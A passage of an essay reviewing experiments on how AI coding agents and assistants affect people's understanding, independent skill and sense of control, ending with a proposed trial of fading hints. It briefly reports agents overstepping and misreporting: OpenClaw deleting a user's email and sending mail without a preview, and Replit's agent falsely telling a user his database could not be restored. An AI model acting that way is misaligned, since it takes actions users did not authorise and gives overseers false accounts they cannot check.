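Someone guessing between two snippets would be right half the time, so the agent's users barely recognised their own programs. A developer can make up for this by opening the file and looking. The question about purpose matters more, because a person who doesn't know what a piece of code is for may not know where to make a repair.

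There was no real gap on the last type of question, which comes closest to testing whether students can predict how the program behaves. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent still teaches people how the website behaves, if not how the code works. Students could also have answered some of them from general knowledge of web programming. For example, one asked what would happen to the page elements if a line that centred them were removed. The experiment therefore shows a clear loss in recognising and explaining code, but no measurable loss in predicting what it does.

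The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had only the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well despite their different quiz results. A statistical model suggests that two effects cancelled out. On a scale from 0 to 1, starting with better code raised the agent group's score by 0.18, while lower comprehension reduced it by 0.20. With a small remaining difference of 0.07, the agent group's total advantage was about 0.04, which could easily be due to chance.

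The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the agent group's lower quiz scores are good evidence that the assistant had an effect. The evidence for the explanation of the extension result is weaker because the researchers did not randomize comprehension. Students who cared more about the task may have both learned more about their code and worked harder on the extension.

### A veto is not the same as understanding

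The agent's users had more control than many approval prompts give. They could read each edit line by line, refuse it and ask for something else, but they still scored well below people who had to write or adapt the code. People who approve changes can keep the power to stop them without understanding much of what they allow.

To veto a change, people only have to judge whether it is acceptable. Students in this experiment could often do this by playing the game. If a click put an A where a B belonged, they could reject the edit or ask for a fix without knowing which function was wrong. If they had written the function themselves, they would have had to decide how to store the board, when to switch players and where to check for a win. The agent made those decisions for its users, and one of them said, "I didn't have to think at all."

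How people reviewed the edits was related to what they understood. Some students appear in more than one row of this table because they changed their approach as they worked. Background skill is the score on a web programming quiz students took before the task.

| How the student handled edits | Students | Comprehension | Background skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another prompt, which accepted them automatically | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
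| Rejected them or changed them by hand | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Accepted all files at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

The order stayed the same after the researchers allowed for background skill. Even the most careful group scored lower than the average chatbot user, who got about 84 percent if the four question types count equally. But seven students are too few to show whether careful review helps. Every group that used the agent could review its edits, so we can't tell how much worse people would have done without the veto.

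Quiz scores also varied with how students wrote their prompts. About 79 percent of prompts copied a requirement from the task description, and the 25 students who did this averaged 65.4 percent on the quiz. The nine who translated a requirement into code terms, for example by naming the HTML element they wanted, averaged 74.3 percent. Translating a requirement may help students understand the code, or they may be able to do it because they already understand the code.

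Asking for an explanation did not guarantee understanding either. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 63.5 percent, the lowest of any prompting group. However, Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills* describes an experiment with 52 mostly junior engineers in which those who asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions showed stronger mastery. The six students may have asked for explanations because they were already confused.

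Students noticed that they understood less when they used the agent, but they still liked it. Those who had used the chatbot rated it 2.7 out of 5 for future tasks and the agent 3.9. One agent user rarely reviewed the edits, despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". Telling people that they understand less may therefore do little to change how they work.

### Other people, other code and newer models

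With 27 students in each group, the largest gaps in the quiz are unlikely to be due to chance. The sample is a bigger problem for claims about working developers, because all the participants were students who earned course credit and would never have to maintain the game.

The task was also new to everyone. That alone can't explain why one group understood less, but it may have widened the gap. A developer who asks an agent to change a familiar program already knows much of the surrounding code, so there is less they could fail to learn.

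In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested a broader group of 35 people, including professional developers. Each participant wrote one small Java program alone, wrote another with a language model in a chat window, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them.

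| Program | Average time to write it | Planted errors found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the model | 14 min 31 s | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People understood code they had produced with the model less well than their own, but much better than a stranger's. (The unseen program contained five errors and the others four, so the last row isn't an exact comparison.) They did better on programs they had written alone partly because they remembered the code. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59.3 percent of the errors they found in their own programs, compared with 34.3 percent in those written with the model. Five also said that mistakes they made while programming had shown them where to look.

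The gap may have been smaller here because people using a chat window still had to fit the code into their program. Those who relied heavily on generated code and copied the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error, and an agent makes it easier to work that way.

Some studies do not find a loss of understanding. In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, Qiao and Haque (2025) had 18 graduate students add features to existing code, and Copilot helped them work faster and pass more tests. Oertel and colleagues describe a later version of that study as finding no gain in comprehension, and cite a separate experiment with 21 people that found no major difference. People working with someone else's code may start with so little understanding that they lose less by delegating.

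The model's age is a weaker objection than it first seems. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and students needed about six prompts to build the game with it. A newer agent might need only one, which would give its user even less reason to look at the code. It might also write clearer code, which could help, since agent users with shorter programs did better on the quiz. But a better model doesn't give people a reason to read the code, so I expect some gap to remain wherever they need only a working result to continue.

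### Regret after a successful action

People can also understand what an agent did and still wish it had asked first. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, and rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
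| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the text was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning dissatisfaction with an action the user would not have authorised, even if the agent did it well. One student admitted having told the agent to send the email but still expected a chance to review its wording first.

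The students knew that the agent had sent the email, but their problem was that they couldn't veto it. A preview would probably have satisfied most of them, because anyone who can write to a professor can judge a draft. The game builders could veto code and already had previews of every change, but the previews weren't enough because the builders only partly understood the code.

The evidence for regret without error has other possible explanations. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the discomfort may have been about quality. The study design may also have contributed, since everyone did the tasks in the same order and the researchers used a version of OpenClaw that sends messages without a preview.

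The researchers conclude that high stakes alone don't make people demand approval, since the submission check had the highest stakes and the lowest demand for approval. But in that task the agent only identified the right file and submitted nothing, so the student could check its answer before acting on it. The comparison shows that people want a say before an agent acts towards someone else, but not how they would feel about an agent that submitted their coursework unasked. Surprises can bother people even when nothing leaves the computer. Eight students objected to an unannounced schedule file in their folder.

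### When a correct result is enough

A correct result doesn't show that the person who submitted it understands it. For *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen observed ten experienced developers using a coding agent on an unfamiliar program. One passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another passed few but explained theirs well. The other eight did well on both measures or badly on both. In the game experiment, novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it. A manager who sees only finished work could therefore assign its maintenance to someone who doesn't understand it.

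For maintenance, the harm from not understanding the work depends on how often someone will have to return to it. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, using the model saved about ten minutes of writing and added 30 seconds to the later search for errors, so writing by hand would save time overall only after about 20 such searches. But people who had used the model also missed roughly one more error in every three programs, and a single missed error in a payment system could far outweigh the ten minutes saved. The programs were tiny, and several participants expected the difference to grow with the size of the task.

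Explaining the work is a stricter requirement, because a researcher who publishes an analysis or an engineer who hands over a system has to answer questions about choices the agent made. The agent may give a good answer when asked afterwards, but the person still has to be able to tell whether it is right. The same problem arises in supervision. Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database, and he discovered the error only by trying. Someone who relies on the agent both to do the work and to explain it has no independent way to notice such an error.

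For many tasks, users don't need to understand how the work was done. If a script renames 200 holiday photos and the user keeps the originals until the new names look right, it doesn't matter whether they could explain the script. Eleven of Oertel and colleagues' participants were happier to delegate when a task was less critical, less complex or easy to verify, which seems sensible. But ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially in the experiment. One stopped checking as soon as the tests passed and called the rest "a problem for my future self".

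The check has to cover everything the user cares about. If a disk cleanup leaves 70 gigabytes free, the user can tell that the assistant deleted something large, but not whether their photos survived. To notice the loss, they need to know which folders are gone and whether another copy exists, but not how `rm -r` works. Someone who will write the next cleanup script also needs to understand the command.

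## What can people do once the assistant is gone?

A user may know which folders an assistant deleted to free up disk space and still be unable to do the same job alone the next time the disk fills up. To measure how well people work alone, researchers have to take the assistant away and give people similar tasks. Several teams have done this, and their results range from clear losses to modest gains.

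### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised online experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the result just by typing "answer?". After the 12th problem, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone.

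The second experiment added a short pretest and gave people 11 problems with the AI and then three without it. The third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test, with five questions with the AI and then three without it. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or a basic skill test. The table shows how the rest did on the last three problems.

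| Task | People | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the skip rates in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably overestimates the loss. The analysis included only people who solved at least three of the first 12 problems, and the AI could do that for them. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI but only 6 of 191 from the group with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment excluded people based on the pretest instead, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

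Participants received a fixed payment and lost nothing by guessing, so Liu and colleagues treat a skipped problem as a sign that someone had stopped trying. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Lack of practice could also explain the skipping, because someone who copied the answers to the hard problems has not practised solving them and has more reason to give up on the next one. The experiments can't separate these explanations. They also can't show whether the loss lasts, because everyone took the test immediately afterwards.

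### Who asks for the answer

After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had mainly used it.

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

The decline seems to come from the participants who asked the AI for answers. This comparison is only correlational, because the researchers assigned access to the AI but participants chose how to use it. Those who asked for every answer may have been less skilled, more tired or more eager to get paid and leave, and might have done badly on the last three problems anyway.

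The people who ignored the AI show how large such differences can be. They had much the same practice as the group without AI, yet solved 89 percent of the problems, while that group solved 77 percent. The AI can hardly have taught them anything, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. Pretest scores didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the pretest had only three easy problems, so it was a poor way to predict who would struggle with hard ones.

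The random assignment shows that access to AI lowered the average by about 6 points. If access harmed only the 61 percent who wanted answers, it lowered their average by about 10 points. If it harmed the people who asked for hints just as much, it lowered each group's average by about 7. The random comparison is consistent with both possibilities, so the experiment doesn't establish that hints are harmless.

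### Learning something new with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 Python programmers up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

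The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. They scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the group without AI, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. The AI group saved little time on average, but all 26 finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 people without AI.

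Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four people who only had it write the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 percent. Two others had it write the code and then asked questions about it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. Four people who kept asking it to fix or check their work took 31 minutes and scored 24 percent, so relying on the AI wasn't always quick. The groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so these figures are only a reason to run a larger experiment.

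Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI access had the opposite effect in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study and write an essay about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. Some could use ChatGPT or any other AI, and the rest could use only sources such as Google and Wikipedia. Supervisors watched both groups. All the students took a test without AI immediately afterwards, and another, unannounced, about a week later.

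Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3 percent. On the second test a week later, they scored 3.9 points higher than the other group, which averaged 50.0 percent, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students with AI access were also more likely to cheat on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for 17 to 22 percent of the gain on that test. The researchers found no cheating on the second test.

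How long the gains lasted varied with how students used the AI. The next table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A gain of 0.2 would move an average student ahead of about 58 percent of the students without AI.

| What students used AI for | Share of AI users | First test | Test a week later | Essay with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
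|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with their own work | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Doing the work for them | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had AI do the work submitted by far the best essays, but a week later their advantage was gone. This is weak evidence at best, because the group probably had fewer than ten students and they had chosen to delegate. The overall gain from access to AI is better evidence, because the researchers assigned access at random.

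Several differences could explain why these students gained when the programmers and the fraction solvers lost. People can learn what gene editing does from an explanation, but they need practice to multiply fractions. The students could also win money for correct answers. Perhaps most important, AI didn't shorten their work. Both groups used nearly all of the 35 minutes, but the students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching.

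People working unsupervised can use the time AI saves to stop early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and links generative AI to less study time and less learning. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the exam losses from AI were mostly among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on their homework as their classmates scored the same. Neither study assigned AI at random, but both fit the idea that people learn less when AI replaces study time.

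### Skills that professionals already have

Losing an established skill is a different risk from failing to learn a new one. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their four centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before and in 22.4 percent of 648 in the three months after.

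The study is observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone made the doctors less skilled.

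A later study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
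|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods, so there was no clear sign that the doctors had lost skill or learned from the AI.

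The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. The uncertainty is wide enough that the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have fallen by as much as 24 percent. AI also hadn't raised their detection rate while they had it, so they may have relied on it too little for its removal to matter. The Norwegian doctors went through the three periods in a fixed order, so other changes over time could have affected this result too. Together, the two studies justify checking professionals' unaided performance from time to time, but they don't show that AI generally erodes expert skill.

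### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hints do less harm than answers by assigning nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school to three groups. The trial took place in autumn 2023 and covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school. The third had only textbooks and notes.

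Students with the plain chatbot did 48 percent better than the textbook group during practice, but 17 percent worse in an exam without AI. The tutor largely prevented this loss. The researchers assigned the kind of help, so more capable students couldn't choose the hints, whereas in the fraction experiments they could. But the tutor combined hints with teachers' input, so the result doesn't show how much the hints alone helped.

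Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI. Encouraging people to work with the AI instead of delegating to it raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations in four experiments and made no clear difference in the other two. Written advice on using AI raised scores in one experiment, but in another it only reduced how often students pasted in questions. Such advice is therefore not a reliable substitute for a well-designed assistant.

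These results mostly compare hints with answers, and hints can work better than answers without working better than independent practice. Students who used the tutor in Turkey did about as well as those who used textbooks. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiment, people learned more from explanations alone than from practice without AI help, but only within the same short session.

### Keeping answers available

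Giving hints instead of answers can discourage weaker learners, and people can get round the restriction by using another chatbot. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested whether people would delegate less even if they could still get the answer. They gave 704 people nine fraction problems for practice and six more as a test without AI. Their assistant explained how to approach each problem and gave the full solution only if the person explicitly asked.

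People who had practised with this assistant solved 62 percent of the test problems, compared with 65 percent for people who had practised without AI. The difference was not significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss as large as the 6 points Liu and colleagues found. Fewer than 40 percent of the people with the basic assistant asked for a full answer, whereas 61 percent in the earlier experiment said they had used the AI mainly for answers. Having to ask explicitly may have discouraged some people, but Maier and colleagues did not compare this assistant with one that gave answers straight away.

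They did randomly assign two additions. The first was feedback between problems, which described how much help the person had requested and what that meant for their learning, and prompted them to reflect on whether they understood the method. The second was a reward for correct answers, worth 10 points if the person worked alone or with general guidance, 5 if they were given an intermediate result and 1 if they were given the full solution.

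Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about 50 percent. The second result was barely significant, and only because the researchers had predicted its direction in advance. The reward made people use the assistant less overall but didn't significantly improve their performance on the test.

Similar numbers of people with and without feedback asked the assistant for at least one full answer. After taking one answer, people without feedback also took the next one 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people with feedback. But feedback only brought people's scores close to those of people who had practised without AI, so the assistant still didn't help someone whose only goal is to learn fractions.

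### What people who do well alone tell the assistant

People's messages to an assistant also give some indication of how well they will do without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people solved endgame puzzles from two board games, first with an AI coach and then alone. The coach would reveal the best next move on request. The researchers looked for patterns in the conversations of 139 people playing *Connect Four*, then checked the main ones with 111 people playing *Othello*.

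In both games, people who more often explained their own thinking to the coach did better alone. One player, for example, reasoned that a move would let the opponent block a diagonal and decided against it. Among the *Othello* players, those who more often asked what to do next did worse alone, even though they had done better with the coach. An assistant that judges people's skill from work it helped with could therefore rate less skilled people above more skilled ones.

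Without the coach, the *Othello* players did no better on average than 100 people who had never had it, though they rated their own success higher. Only the players who explained their thinking in at least 40 percent of their messages did significantly better than that group, by 1.78 discs per game on a 64-square board.

People who explain their moves may be more interested in the game. The pattern remained after Li and colleagues adjusted for each person's first unaided move, confidence and self-rated skill, but it would be difficult to rule out that these people were generally more willing to think hard. Li and colleagues also rewrote some real messages and sent them to the AI coach again. Rewriting a message to ask for the next move made the coach more likely to give it away, while asking about the previous move made the coach describe the board more. People's wording can therefore change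 the help they get, but this test didn't measure whether that help improved anyone's later play.

Gajos and Mamykina found that choosing an answer first didn't help people learn. This is a reason for caution about making users explain themselves before an assistant helps them. Explaining a move takes more thought than choosing one, so it may work better, but testing this would require randomly assigning people to do it.

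### Whether fading works is a separate question

Trials that gradually reduce an AI assistant's help are hard to find, and the experiments above all removed the AI abruptly. The closest trials that Contractor and Reyes list tested other changes. One varied the order and difficulty of practice problems for each student. Another, in a 12-week chess course, compared a system that gave tips at key moments with one that also let players ask for them.

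Evidence that hints help doesn't show what students can do without them. A student who gets a hint with every problem has never had to start one without help, and might always need hints. Fading, which means gradually withdrawing the hints, depends on further assumptions that the trials did not test.

Fading assumes that full help is useful at the start. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, which predates the current models, provides some support for this. People who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who got none. Fading also assumes that the assistant can tell when someone is ready for less help, which the *Othello* results suggest it can't do from assisted work alone. Finally, fading assumes that reducing help in response to progress works better than giving constant hints.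 If it doesn't, designers could avoid the difficult job of estimating each user's skill.

### A trial of fading

A useful trial would randomly assign people to full help, constant hints or fading help for several weeks of real work. New analysts learning to query a company's database would be suitable because they have to produce results while they learn. A fourth group without AI would show whether any of the designs teaches more than ordinary practice. Ideally, a fifth group would get the fading group's average schedule of help, regardless of individual progress. If the fifth group learned as much as the fading group, the assistant wouldn't need to track each person's skill.

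Everyone would take a test without AI before the trial, a week after it ended and again three months later, with new problems each time. The delay matters because poor results straight after the AI is removed can reflect annoyance or surprise as well as lost skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that existing experiments don't replace a delayed test of whether people can check claims without help. The analysts should therefore also look for errors in queries written by an AI, since many of them would use the skill that way at work. Letting people skip problems and recording how long they tried would measure persistence.

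Someone would have to supervise the tests, because in Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. During the weeks of work, the researchers should also record who turned to another chatbot and keep those people in their original groups, since a design that leads users to switch chatbots hasn't taught them to work alone.

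The trial also has to count the correct queries each person completes and the hours they take, including time spent on repairs. Hints and fading will probably slow people down at first. An employer might accept 5 percent less work in exchange for having analysts who can manage during an outage, but not 40 percent less.

Researchers would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between them. If scores on the first test correlated strongly (0.7) with later scores, adjusting for them would reduce the number to about 200 per group. Few employers train that many analysts at once, so several would have to take part, or an AI company could run the trial with volunteers among its users. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled studies can measure learning, but not on the scale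 at which people use AI, while usage data covers that scale but doesn't show what people learn. A company that gave its volunteers an occasional task without AI could measure both how they use AI and what they learn.

Fading would be worth building if, after three months, people who had used it did better alone than people who had received constant hints, and had completed nearly as much work. If the two groups did about equally well alone, constant hints would be better because they are much simpler to provide.
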